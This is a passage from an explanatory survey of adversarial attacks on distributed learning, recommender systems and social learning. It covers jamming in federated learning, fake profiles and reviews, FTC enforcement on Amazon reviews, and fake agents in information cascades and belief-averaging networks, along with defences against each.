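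They also tested a server that applies each update as it arrives. Training no longer stalled, but late updates were applied to a model that had changed since the client computed them. In one run, the jamming lasted from about the 39th update to the 45th, and the model's error kept rising for about 15 more updates after the jamming stopped. The model mostly recovered, reaching a final accuracy of 62.6 percent, compared with 62.8 percent without jamming. Continuous jamming did more harm in a test with another kind of model.

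Waiting therefore protects accuracy but takes time, and large systems can't wait for every phone. According to *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning* (2024), production systems pick more clients than they need in each round, use the fastest and discard the rest. The model may then be biased against people with slow devices, even without an attacker. In such a system, an adversary can delay updates until the round is over, which has the same effect as blocking them.

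### When every link is cut

An adversary may instead stop all participants from communicating. Demir and colleagues simulated 100 vehicles, 94 of which had data for learning to tell malicious safety messages from normal ones. Each vehicle merged its model with those of the vehicles in range, without a server. The researchers then cut off more and more vehicles, starting with those that had done best with sharing.

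| Vehicles cut off | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 70 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| All | 0.68 | 0.47 |

The bottom row is the same as learning alone, which is what total denial forces the vehicles to do. The average fell gradually, but the worst-off vehicle lost nearly everything it had gained from the others once 70 were cut off. At 0.47 it was doing no better than a coin toss. (The lowest figures are less reliable than the averages, since a vehicle had only 36 test messages on average and some had as few as three.)

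False data could do more damage than silence. When Demir and colleagues flipped all the training labels of 70 vehicles, average accuracy fell to 0.53 and the lowest to 0.31. Sharing didn't cause all of that drop, since those 70 vehicles would have learned from wrong labels on their own too. Silence can't make the vehicles less accurate than they would be learning alone, because each one keeps training on all its own data whether or not it receives anything from others. Agents that have given up some of their ability to learn alone, such as the bandit agents that divide the arms among themselves, don't have this protection. A federated server with no training data of its own is even more vulnerable.

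### Noticing the silence

A learner who knows how many messages to expect can at least notice when some are missing. *AetherWeave* (2026) uses this to warn nodes of eclipse attacks. Each node asks others for records of who is in the network. It chooses random numbers that determine which records belong in each reply, and discards any others. An adversary therefore can't fill a reply with records of its accomplices and can only withhold honest ones. In a network of n nodes, the number of different records a node should collect per round is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ and varies little by chance. A node that expects about 1,000 records and receives 300 should assume something is wrong. The adversary could avoid the alarm by letting enough honest records through, but the victim could then use them to connect to honest nodes, weakening its isolation.

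A federated server also has a record of which clients it has asked for updates. In the experiment of Severi and colleagues, the server would pick each client about 45 times between rounds 30 and 300. If the adversary kept blocking the same five clients, each would fail to respond about 45 times in a row, and a count of missed responses per client would easily distinguish this from occasional packet loss. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* recommends tracking dropouts over time. However, the count can't distinguish a blocked phone from a discarded one, and it doesn't recover the missing data. A review site can't keep such a count because nobody knows how many reviews a restaurant should have.

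### Carrying on with old messages

Agents that notice a gap must still decide how to handle it. In Chen and colleagues' method, receivers reuse the last value that came through a blocked link, and this is combined with a defence against lying neighbours. Each agent holds a position in d dimensions, such as a proposed meeting point on a map (d = 2). The honest agents must agree on a point, which should lie within the region spanned by their own starting positions, apart from small disturbances, so that liars can't drag them outside it.

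An agent that may have up to F lying neighbours takes the region spanned by the positions that remain after leaving out F of those it received, and repeats this for every possible choice of F. The safe kernel is the overlap of all these regions. At least one region is spanned by honest positions alone, and the kernel lies inside it, so every point in the kernel is safe whoever the liars are. For example, in one dimension with F = 1, suppose the reports are 4, 5 and 90. Leaving out one at a time gives the ranges 4 to 5, 4 to 90 and 5 to 90, which overlap only at 5.

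The kernel may be empty if there are too few neighbours. Chen and colleagues require at least (d + 1)F + 1, which means seven neighbours for two dimensions and two liars. This number comes from Helly's theorem in geometry, which guarantees that all the regions overlap if every d + 1 of them share a point. Any d + 1 regions together leave out at most (d + 1)F positions, so at least one position belongs to all d + 1.

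In each round, an agent computes points in the safe kernels of selected groups of its neighbours' positions and moves part of the way towards the centre of those points. Honest agents always move within the region they already span, so an honest neighbour's old position is still inside the region spanned by the starting positions. A blocked link therefore acts as a delay and doesn't add a false value.

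In a simulation with ten honest agents, two liars and intermittent blocking, the honest agents reached agreement. When receivers instead treated missing messages as zeros, all the honest agents ended up at zero.

The guarantee requires a well-connected network as well as enough neighbours. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must have a member who listens to (d + 1)F + 1 or more agents outside that group. Blocking must also be limited so that, over any period, the total time with at least one link blocked doesn't exceed a fixed allowance plus a fixed fraction, less than one, of the period. This limit is easy to meet with a dozen robots but hard to meet in a large network. If 1,000 links each fail independently one percent of the time, all of them are clear at once only about 1/23,000 of the time.

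Agents can agree on a safe point that isn't the best one. Chen and colleagues extend the method to find the choice that minimizes the sum of all agents' objective functions, but only if leaving out any F agents would not change that choice. In Severi and colleagues' experiment, the five silenced clients held data that few others had, and leaving them out did change what the model learned. They also stayed silent for the rest of training, so no newer message ever replaced their last one.

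## Injected content in recommender systems: fake profiles, ratings and reviews

Blocking someone's messages usually takes some control over the network, but adding false ones may take only an account. Shops and review sites invite contributions from strangers. The recommender system, the software that chooses which products, films or restaurants each visitor sees, learns from these contributions, and so do visitors when they look at the stars and read the reviews.

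### How a recommender learns from its users

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts how much a person will like something from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Suppose five diners have rated four restaurants from one to five stars, and Ana hasn't yet been to the café. The last two rows are fake profiles added later in the example.

| | Noodle bar | Pizzeria | Steakhouse | Café |
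|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Chloe | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Emil | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Fake 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Fake 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

A simple recommender compares Ana with each other diner on the three restaurants she has rated. If their ratings differ by d stars in total, that diner's opinion of the café gets a weight of 1/(1 + d). Ben and Chloe each differ from Ana by one star, so each has a weight of 1/2. Dev and Emil each differ by ten stars and have a weight of 1/11. Ana's predicted rating for the café is the weighted average:

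$$\frac{\frac12\cdot 2+\frac12\cdot 1+\frac1{11}\cdot 5+\frac1{11}\cdot 4}{\frac12+\frac12+\frac1{11}+\frac1{11}}\approx 2.0.$$

The two fake profiles agree with Ana about everything she has rated, so each has a weight of 1, twice that of Ben or Chloe. Including them raises the prediction to 3.9, and the system may well recommend a café that the real diners most like Ana disliked.

If the fakes had instead given the other three restaurants 1, 1 and 5 stars, each fake would have had a weight of 1/12, and the prediction would have risen only to 2.3. Both pairs give the café five stars, but only the first pair's other ratings resemble Ana's. A plain average of the café's ratings would have gone from 3.0 to 3.7 with either pair. Matching people by taste therefore protects Ana from fakes with other tastes, but gives extra influence to fakes whose ratings resemble hers.

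Real recommenders use far more ratings and better measures of similarity. Some use factorisation, which describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. The numbers are chosen so that combining a user's list with an item's list reproduces the known ratings. Fake ratings can shift an item's numbers, which changes the predictions for many users.

### Promotion, demotion and general damage

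*Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) describes attackers who try to get an item recommended to as many users as possible, or to as few as possible. The fake diners above promote the café. If they gave it one star instead of five, they would demote it, and the rating predicted for Ana would fall from 2.0 to 1.4.

Other attackers want to make everyone's recommendations worse. *PORE* (2023) presents a defence with a proof of robustness, and measures the damage by comparing the items recommended to a user with and without the fake users. An attacker who displaces seven of a user's ten recommended films may not care what replaces them. For the user, this can be as bad as denial of service, even though no messages were blocked.

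In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, a study of the Amazon marketplace, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) estimate that buying bad reviews for a competitor is far less profitable for a seller than buying good ones for itself. The attacker has to pay full price for the competitor's product, and some of the customers who leave the competitor go to a third seller. The victim also has a strong reason to investigate and complain to Amazon. These drawbacks might not stop someone who only wants to do harm.

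### From hand-made profiles to generated ones

Researchers have studied these attacks for more than twenty years. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites a 2004 paper by Lam and Riedl on "shilling", the practice of posing as an ordinary customer to promote something. Early attackers built fake profiles by simple rules. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) describes a random attack, which combines the target item with randomly chosen ones, and a bandwagon attack, which combines it with very popular ones. The bandwagon attack makes sense given the toy table, because a profile that rates popular items has something in common with many users.

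From the mid-2010s, researchers began to calculate the most damaging fake ratings instead of choosing them by rule. This is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. If F is the set of fake ratings and θ stands for everything the recommender learns, the attacker wants to solve

$$\max_F\; G(\theta_F), \qquad \theta_F=\arg\min_\theta\; \text{error}(\theta;\ \text{real ratings}+F),$$

where G is the attacker's gain. The inner problem is the recommender's ordinary training, which fits the real and fake ratings together. The outer problem is the attacker's choice of fakes, given how that training will respond. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, solved a version of this for two popular kinds of factorisation, while also making the fakes behave like normal users to avoid detection.

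An attack tuned to one kind of recommender may work less well on another. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) therefore separates attacks built for a specific algorithm from those designed without regard to the algorithm, and extends the first type to neural network recommenders.

Recent attacks need very few fake profiles. *IndirectAD* (2025) promotes a target item through a second item that links the target to the users the attacker wants to reach. In experiments on four public datasets and three recommenders, the attack increased the target's exposure even with only about five fake profiles for every 10,000 users (0.05 percent).

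Even a small share of fake profiles can matter, despite theorems that tolerate Byzantine agents in almost half of a neighbourhood, because most users never rate most items. If only five of a site's 10,000 users have rated an obscure film, five fake profiles that rate it make up half of its raters. The total share of fake accounts on a site is therefore a poor measure of how safe any one item is, and new or obscure items are the most exposed.

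Making fake profiles more effective can also make them easier to spot, for instance if they all look alike. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and Yuan, 2025) describes an attack that generates fake users with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data step by step, and adds a mechanism to keep their behaviour varied. On three real-world datasets and five recommenders, these fakes promoted items more strongly than those of earlier attacks and were harder to detect. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) covers recommenders that use other information besides ratings. A fake with plausible ratings could still stand out there, so the paper's method generates profiles that fit the extra information too.

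Language models have also made it easy to write convincing text. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) uses generated reviews to attack recommenders. This matters because some recommenders learn from the text of reviews as well as from star ratings.

Language models can also help detect fake profiles. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first picks out suspicious users with behavioural tests that need little computation, then uses a language model to check whether the items in each suspect's history make sense together, given their titles and descriptions. This second step can catch a fake profile that looks normal numerically but contains an odd collection of products. The method was effective against six types of attack and also worked on attacks that were not in its training data. It should work less well on fakes whose histories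 do make sense, and the most common fakes on Amazon seem to be of this kind, because real shoppers post them.

### Ratings for the algorithm, reviews for people

Attackers can use false ratings to influence a recommender's calculations and false reviews to persuade readers. A single five-star review can do both. Its rating can also sway shoppers, who look at average ratings, and the extra sales can lift the product in search results.

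*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 10,000 people in the United Kingdom that separated the effects of star ratings and review text on shoppers. Each person visited an imitation of Amazon, chose one of five equally priced headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners, and had a chance of receiving it for free. The consumer organisation Which? had tested the products and classed one of the five as a "Best Buy" and another as a "Don't Buy", but the shoppers didn't see these verdicts.

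With honest reviews, roughly one shopper in ten picked the "Don't Buy" product. Inflating its star rating raised that share by 5.8 percentage points, and adding fake written reviews raised it by about another 6. Sloppy fake reviews, including some whose writers admitted to being paid, had similar effects to more convincing ones.

Akesson and colleagues then asked another 1,000 people, who had accurate information, how much they would pay for each product. By this measure, the stars and text together cost shoppers about 12 cents for each dollar spent. People who shopped online more often were more affected, so experience doesn't seem to protect shoppers much. A warning at the top of the search page, with tips on spotting fakes, reduced the loss by 44 percent.

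The 12-cent figure shouldn't be applied to online shopping in general. Every shopper in the fake-review groups saw a bad product with fake praise, had to choose something, and had no price differences to go by. To estimate the effect on a real market, we need to know how many products have fake reviews and how their competitors respond.

### How common fake reviews are

How common fakes appear to be depends on how people look for them. Akesson and colleagues cite an analysis of 720 million Amazon reviews that judged about 42 percent fake or unreliable. "Fake or unreliable" is a broad category, and nobody can verify all 720 million judgments.

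In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) instead collected data by hand from private Facebook groups, where they found sellers of a wide range of Amazon products buying reviews. Usually, a group member buys the product on Amazon, posts a five-star review, and gets the money back from the seller, sometimes with an extra $5 to $10. Because the purchase is real, Amazon marks the review as a "verified purchase".

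Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants found about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers in this way. Gandhi and colleagues used these products to estimate that, when a seller bought reviews for a product, an average of about 47 percent of the product's reviews were fake. In their data, 19 percent of products had bought reviews, but the share across all of Amazon may well be lower because they built the data around searches in which at least one seller was buying reviews.

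Reviews by paid shoppers are hard to catch one at a time. Older fakes were often short or badly written and came in bursts, as *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) explains, but a paid shopper with a real account can write a normal review. The same study followed 16,000 products whose sellers were soliciting reviews. Amazon delisted only about 16 of them (0.1 percent), and when it removed individual reviews, new ones soon replaced them.

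Sellers who buy reviews hire from a limited pool of shoppers, so their products tend to share unusually many reviewers. This overlap is hard to avoid across a few thousand hired shoppers, even if each one looks ordinary alone. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) uses this pattern to identify the sellers.

### What they do to buyers and sellers

Shoppers know that fake reviews exist but can't tell which products have them. Gandhi and colleagues showed 401 people Amazon product pages and paid them according to how accurately they estimated the chance that each product had bought reviews. The average estimate was 42 percent for products with bought reviews and 39 percent for products without them. In a smaller survey that also let people read the reviews, those who did gave almost identical estimates for the two groups, 35.2 and 34.8 percent.

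This inability causes two kinds of error. Let q be a product's true quality, R its displayed rating, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and F the event that its seller bought reviews. If an honest product's rating equals its quality, a sensible shopper expects

$$E[q\mid R]=P(F\mid R)\,E[q\mid R,F]+\bigl(1-P(F\mid R)\bigr)R.$$

Suppose two products are both rated 0.9, but only one rating is accurate and the other product is really worth 0.5. A shopper who thinks that 40 percent of products with this rating are manipulated, and knows that those are typically worth 0.5, will value both at 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. This overvalues the manipulated product, which Gandhi and colleagues call misinformation, and undervalues the other, which they call mistrust. Mistrust can hurt honest sellers even in a market where nobody manipulates ratings.

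To find out which matters more, they estimated how demand on Amazon responds to price and perceived quality, then simulated the same market without fakes. With fakes, sellers who bought reviews sold 25.4 percent more units than in the simulation, and honest sellers sold 4.1 percent fewer. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* gives figures of 27.2 and 4.4 percent from the 2025 version of the work. The products that gained were generally worse. A genuine customer would give five stars to a product with bought reviews about 41 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for an honest seller's product.

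Shoppers lost an average of about 15 cents each, in a market where the median product with bought reviews cost about $24. (The introduction to the 2024 draft gives the loss as 24 cents, but 15 cents fits the draft's detailed results.) Relative to price, this is far below the loss of 12 cents per dollar in the British experiment, partly because not every product was a bad buy and partly because honest sellers cut their prices to compete. Nearly all the harm came from misinformation. Mistrust alone left shoppers about 3 cents better off, because sellers who can't prove their quality have to compete on price.

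The simulations also suggest why a platform might not try very hard to remove fake reviews. If the fakes disappeared and shoppers trusted reviews again, Amazon's revenue would rise by about 1 percent. If shoppers remained mistrustful, its revenue would fall by about 0.8 percent, because they would still underrate good products but no longer overrate bad ones. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) conclude in the later version that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, which is consistent with the 1 percent gain. But a platform that quietly removes fakes loses revenue at once and has to wait for trust to return before it gains any.

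Each fake review costs the seller about as much as making the product plus 25% of its price, which covers tax, fees and Amazon's commission. For a $24 product that costs $8 to make, that is $14. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that most sellers who bought reviews would recover the cost of the first one within a few quarters, while only about half of honest sellers would do so within two years. These figures leave out the risk of punishment.

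### The US ban

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, banned buying or selling fake reviews in its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). The rule also prohibits paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and certain reviews by insiders who don't disclose their connection. UCLA Anderson Review gives the maximum penalty as almost $52,000 per violation. With a fine that large, even a small chance of punishment should outweigh the profit from a $14 review.

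Enforcement started slowly. By December 2025, the FTC had alleged a breach of the rule in only one case, which was mainly about false earnings claims, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). That month the agency sent warning letters to ten companies. In April 2026 it accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews that its employees had written. The company and its owners settled and must pay $750,000 of a $4 million judgment.

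Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the US government and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a home-repair business, in May 2026. The FTC says the company invented five-star reviews to dilute real one-star reviews from its customers. Dilution is easy when people see only the average. For example, adding thirty invented five-star reviews to ten real one-star reviews would raise the average from 1.0 to 4.0.

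The FTC has retreated from policing the tools that write reviews. In 2024 it barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering review generation, after finding that one user had produced over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving companies. It did not allege that any reviews written with Rytr had appeared online. In December 2025 it set the order aside because it decided that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

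These cases show that getting caught can now be expensive, but they don't show whether fakes have become rarer. The detailed Amazon data can't show this either, because they come from 2019 and 2020, long before the ban.

### Whether laboratory attacks resemble real ones

A seller of phone cases doesn't know how Amazon's recommender works, can't see everyone's ratings, and can't retrain a copy of the system to find the most effective fakes. Many laboratory studies assume an attacker who can do some or all of these things. Li, Wang and colleagues assume one with full knowledge of the recommender and concede that this "seems extreme", so one might reasonably doubt that we can learn much about actual fraud from their results.

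Li, Wang and colleagues reply that the assumption lets researchers robustly test how vulnerable a system is to highly motivated attackers. Like the Byzantine assumption, it is useful for testing a defence, but a system that fails against an attacker who knows everything may still be safe from the seller of phone cases.

Some newer attacks close part of the gap, such as Wang and Du's, in which the attacker has only partial knowledge of the system. More importantly, sellers on Amazon can do without this knowledge. Laboratory attackers need it mainly to make fake users resemble real ones, but sellers hire real users, who have their own accounts and shopping histories.

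The evidence from Amazon, though, is mostly about shoppers misled by stars and reviews, and doesn't show how much hired reviewers also distort personal recommendations. The objection seems right about how fraud usually works today, because sellers who can get what they want for $14 a review have little reason to solve a nested optimisation problem. They would have more reason if platforms became good at catching hired reviewers.

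## Injected actions and opinions on social platforms

A fake review misleads the shoppers who read it. A fake purchase, vote or opinion can also mislead people who never see it, because honest people copy it and others then treat those copies as evidence. An adversary may therefore need only a few fakes at the start, and exposing them later doesn't undo the honest copies. How far a fake spreads depends on what people learn from. Some see only others' choices, while others hear their neighbours' beliefs and adjust their own towards them.

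### How a cascade starts

Suppose people arrive one at a time and decide whether to buy an item that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private impression of the item, which is right with probability p = 0.7. Each also sees what everyone before them chose, but not why. The first person follows their own impression, so the second can work out what it was. If the second person's impression differs, the evidence is balanced, and in this model they follow their own. The first two choices therefore reveal both people's private impressions.

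If the first two people both bought, the third knows that both had favourable impressions. If the third person's own impression is unfavourable, the probability of this evidence is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 if the item is good and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 if it is bad, so the item is good with probability 0.147/0.210, or 70 percent. The third person therefore buys whether their own impression is favourable or not. The fourth person learns nothing new from that choice and reasons in the same way, which starts an information cascade.

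If the first two people disagree, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. With a bad item, each pair of arrivals produces two purchases with probability 0.09 and two refusals with probability 0.49, and otherwise the process restarts. The chance that everyone ends up buying the bad item is therefore 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or 15.5 percent. Later arrivals choose correctly 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if they chose alone. More arrivals would not improve this rate, because people in a cascade reveal no new information through their choices.

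### Adding fake buyers

Poojary and Berry (2020), in *Observational Learning with Fake Agents*, add people who always report a purchase. Each arrival is fake with probability ε, independently of the others. Everybody knows ε, but nobody knows who is fake. A refusal must come from an honest person and a purchase might not, so a purchase now counts for less. Its weight, compared with 1 for a refusal, is

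$$\eta=\frac{\log\dfrac{p+(1-p)\varepsilon}{(1-p)+p\varepsilon}}{\log\dfrac{p}{1-p}}.$$

The fraction inside the upper logarithm compares how often a purchase appears when the item is good with how often it appears when the item is bad. η is 1 with no fakes and about 0.65 if a fifth of arrivals are fake.

Each honest person multiplies the number of purchases by η and subtracts the number of refusals. They buy if the result is above 1 and refuse if it is below −1, regardless of their own impression. In between, they follow their impression.

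One would expect more fakes to mean more cascades on bad items. Over most ranges of ε this is roughly true, but the chance drops suddenly at certain thresholds, where people start to need one more purchase in a row before they join in. With α = p/(1 − p), the thresholds are

$$\varepsilon_r=\frac{\alpha-\alpha^{1/r}}{\alpha^{1/r+1}-1},\qquad r=2,3,\ldots$$

For p = 0.7, the first of these thresholds is 0.314. At ε = 0.31, someone who has seen two purchases but has an unfavourable impression puts the chance that the item is good at 50.2 percent, and buys. At ε = 0.32, they put it at 49.7 percent and refuse, so starting a cascade takes three opening purchases instead of two.

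To work out the effect on a bad item, let q be the probability that an arrival reports a purchase while honest people still follow their impressions. At the threshold, q = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.314, or about 0.52. Poojary and Berry derive the chance of a buying cascade immediately below and immediately above the threshold:

$$P_{\text{below}}=\frac{q^r}{1-r(1-q)q^r},\qquad P_{\text{above}}=\frac{q^{r+1}\bigl(1+(1-q)q^r\bigr)}{1-r(1-q)q^r}.$$

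When r = 2, these are 36.5 percent and 21.5 percent, so a seller of bad goods who adds slightly too many fake buyers reduces their chance of success by about two-fifths.

This makes sense because a cascade contains little evidence. Near the threshold, the third person loses almost nothing by following their own impression instead of the crowd. If they follow it, everyone after them learns what it was. The third person has no reason to consider that benefit to others, but the extra fakes happen to make them provide it.

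Fakes can also lead honest people to refuse good items. The table gives the chance of a buying cascade for good and bad items when p = 0.7, and the resulting accuracy of later buyers if the two kinds are equally common.

| Actual share of fakes | Share buyers believe | Bad item: all buy | Good item: all buy | Later buyers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 15.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Barely above zero | The actual share | 13.8% | 75.1% | 80.6% |
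| Just under 31.4% | The actual share | 36.5% | 85.2% | 74.3% |
| Just over 31.4% | The actual share | 21.5% | 76.5% | 77.5% |
| Nearly everyone | The actual share | 34.2% | 79.8% | 72.8% |
| 31.4% | None | 54.0% | 93.7% | 69.9% |
| None | Just over 31.4% | 3.3% | 55.7% | 76.2% |

The second row shows a smaller version of the same surprise. With no fakes, one purchase and one refusal cancel exactly. With a few fakes, the same record counts slightly against the item, so one more refusal is enough to start a cascade of refusals, instead of two. As a result, bad items succeed a little less often than they would with no fakes. But the success rate of good items falls much more, so buyers as a whole are worse off.

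In the fifth row, almost every report is fake, but later buyers still do slightly better than the 70 percent they would manage alone. The few refusals are all honest, so buyers who know how rare honest reports are can learn from how often refusals appear.

*Markovian Analysis of Information Cascades with Fake Agents* (Han, 2024) adds a second kind of fake agent, which always refuses to buy, as a competitor's accounts might. In simulations with a bad item, the sudden drops remain but shrink, and the opposing fakes make a wrong buying cascade less likely for most values of ε. This helps buyers only because the item is bad, and the same accounts would presumably put people off a good one.

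### What buyers have to know

These results assume that everyone knows ε. The last two rows of the table show what happens without that assumption. If 31.4 percent of arrivals are fake but buyers think that none are, buyers give every purchase its full weight, and the ordinary cascade formula applies with q = 0.52. The chance that everyone buys a bad item is then 0.52²/(0.52² + 0.48²), or 54 percent. This assumes that buyers dismiss a stray purchase during a run of refusals as a mistake. The surprising drops disappear, so each additional fake helps the seller. Later buyers are right 69.9 percent of the time, slightly less often than if they had ignored everyone else.

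Buyers can also be too suspicious. If there are no fakes but buyers believe that slightly over 31.4 percent of arrivals are fake, a good item catches on 56 percent of the time instead of 84.5 percent. This resembles the mistrust that Gandhi and colleagues found on Amazon.

Knowing the exact share of fakes across the platform isn't enough to protect buyers either, because the model assumes that fakes arrive at random. If buyers estimate ε to be below 31.4 percent, two purchases at the very beginning start a cascade, so an adversary who gets two fake accounts in first will succeed every time. The assumption of random arrival seems to be the biggest gap between the model and an actual campaign, whose organisers choose which items to promote and when.

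Economists have reached mixed conclusions about how much it harms learning to have a mistaken view of other people. *Learning about informativeness* (2024) contrasts Bohren and Hauser's 2021 finding that learning survives small mistakes of this kind with Frick, Iijima and Ishii's 2020 finding that even a slight misunderstanding of other people's preferences can make a group's learning break down. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026) examines another error, which platforms seem likely to cause. When people see only some of the earlier choices, they may mistake a missing choice for a definite one. Arbitrarily small errors about what is shown can destroy learning, although some settings may still tolerate them.

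A more familiar mistake is to treat every earlier choice as independent evidence. *Learning to Unlearn* (2025) shows that this can sustain cascades in which people are both wrong and confident. Suppose ten people in a row have bought an item on a site with no fake purchases. Only the first two choices carry information, so the odds that the item is good are about 5 to 1. Someone who counts all ten would put the odds at nearly 4,800 to 1. A bad test result from a consumer magazine probably wouldn't change that person's mind, though it could easily sway someone who counted only the first two choices.

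Slightly underrating other people's information can help a group learn. In *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023), people who do this give earlier choices too little weight, and the group learns efficiently because people who rely more on their own evidence reveal more of it. The reason is much the same at Poojary and Berry's thresholds.

### Averaging beliefs

On many platforms, people also say what they believe and how sure they are. Su and Vaidya's agents, who pool evidence about competing hypotheses, do the same. *Social Learning Under Inferential Attacks* (Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues, 2020) examines when liars can drive such a group to the wrong conclusion without visibly breaking its rules.

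In each round, every agent makes a new observation, updates its own belief by Bayes' rule, and then merges the result with its neighbours' updated beliefs. With one true hypothesis $\theta^*$ and one false hypothesis $\theta$, the procedure is easiest to follow in terms of $\lambda$, the logarithm of an agent's odds in favour of the truth. Agent k's new value is

$$\lambda_{k,i}=\sum_{\ell}a_{\ell k}\left(\lambda_{\ell,i-1}+\log\frac{L_\ell(\zeta_{\ell,i}\mid\theta^*)}{L_\ell(\zeta_{\ell,i}\mid\theta)}\right).$$

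Here $a_{\ell k}$ is the weight that k gives to agent $\ell$ (including itself), and the weights sum to one. The observation is $\zeta_{\ell,i}$, and the likelihood $L_\ell(\zeta\mid\theta)$ is the probability of observing $\zeta$ if $\theta$ is true. Each agent adds its latest evidence to its log odds, then takes a weighted average of the agents' updated log odds.

An adversary follows the same steps but uses false likelihoods, written $\hat L$. It doesn't need to know the truth to do this. Suppose everyone's observations point to the truth 80 percent of the time. The adversary treats its own observation as strong evidence for the opposite conclusion, so its contributions are usually wrong.

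Whether this works depends partly on each agent's centrality, $u_k$, which is its share of long-run influence over the network. An agent is more central if many others listen to it, especially if they are influential themselves. Ntemos and colleagues prove that everyone becomes certain of the false hypothesis if

$$\sum_{\text{honest }k}u_k\,E\!\left[\log\frac{L_k(\zeta_k\mid\theta^*)}{L_k(\zeta_k\mid\theta)}\right]<\sum_{\text{adversarial }k}u_k\,E\!\left[\log\frac{\hat L_k(\zeta_k\mid\theta)}{\hat L_k(\zeta_k\mid\theta^*)}\right],$$

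and certain of the truth if the inequality goes the other way. The left side is the evidence for the truth that honest agents add in an average round, weighted by influence. The right side is the false evidence. To prove it, note that repeated averaging spreads each observation through the network until it affects everyone in proportion to the centrality of the agent who made it. By the law of large numbers, everyone's log odds then grow or shrink at a steady rate, which is the left side minus the right. Even a small difference in rate eventually produces certainty.

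An adversary could report nearly infinite confidence, so the model forbids any likelihood below some floor, m. If every agent's observations are right with probability p, and the adversaries reverse and exaggerate theirs as much as the floor allows, the condition implies that they need a share of total influence greater than

$$\frac{\log\frac{p}{1-p}}{\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{1-m}{m}}.$$

With m = 0.005, the adversaries need 21 percent of the influence when p is 0.8 and 29 percent when p is 0.9, because better evidence makes honest agents harder to mislead. Adversaries that could only reverse their evidence, not exaggerate it, would need half of the influence. As m approaches zero, the share they need also approaches zero. A single adversary can then mislead the network whichever hypothesis is true, if its own observations are informative and it knows how much evidence the honest agents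 receive.

Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, simulated 11 honest agents and four adversaries with a floor of 0.005. On a randomly generated network, the adversaries won when p was 0.8 and lost when it was 0.9. If all 15 agents had equal influence, the adversaries would hold 27 percent of it, which is between the shares required at those two values of p. The researchers then arranged the agents in a star with an adversary at the centre, and the adversaries won even when p was 0.9. In a star with equal weights, the central agent has about 35 percent of the influence, and the four adversaries together have 49 percent.

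Adversaries' success also depends on what they know. Ntemos and colleagues prove that adversaries whose observations say nothing about the truth can mislead the network under at most one of the two hypotheses. They can still push it towards one fixed conclusion. A marketer who wants everyone to think that a product is good therefore doesn't need to know anything about it, but a saboteur who wants people to be wrong, whatever the truth, needs some information. In simulations, adversaries that chose their false likelihoods at random never misled the network.

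This is less gloomy than the case of an averaging network, which one stubborn agent can steer to any opinion, because here honest agents keep receiving new evidence. They also have no defenses, since they neither discard extreme beliefs nor try to identify liars. The model suits a network of sensors, which can keep making observations as long as needed. It suits political opinion less well, because most people get very little first-hand evidence about, say, a foreign war and learn nearly everything about it from others.

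### Experiments with single votes

Researchers can rarely test either model on real platforms, because they rarely know which contributions are fake unless they inject the fakes themselves. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, ran a randomised experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. According to MIT News, the experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments. The researchers randomly gave a small share of these a fake upvote or downvote and left the rest alone for comparison.

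The next person to view a comment with a fake upvote was 32 percent more likely to upvote it. These comments ended with ratings 25 percent higher on average and were 30 percent more likely to reach a very high rating. A fake downvote attracted more downvotes, but it also attracted upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting it. The two effects cancelled out.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the fake votes brought in more voters, but the researchers found little evidence that they attracted a different type of voter, such as people who like to vote for popular comments. The researchers could check this because they observed the same users repeatedly. They concluded that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

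This supports the basic assumption of both models, that people give weight to what strangers appear to think. It doesn't support a full cascade, in which people ignore their own judgment. People herded towards fake upvotes on stories about politics, culture and society, and business, but not on stories about economics, IT or general news.

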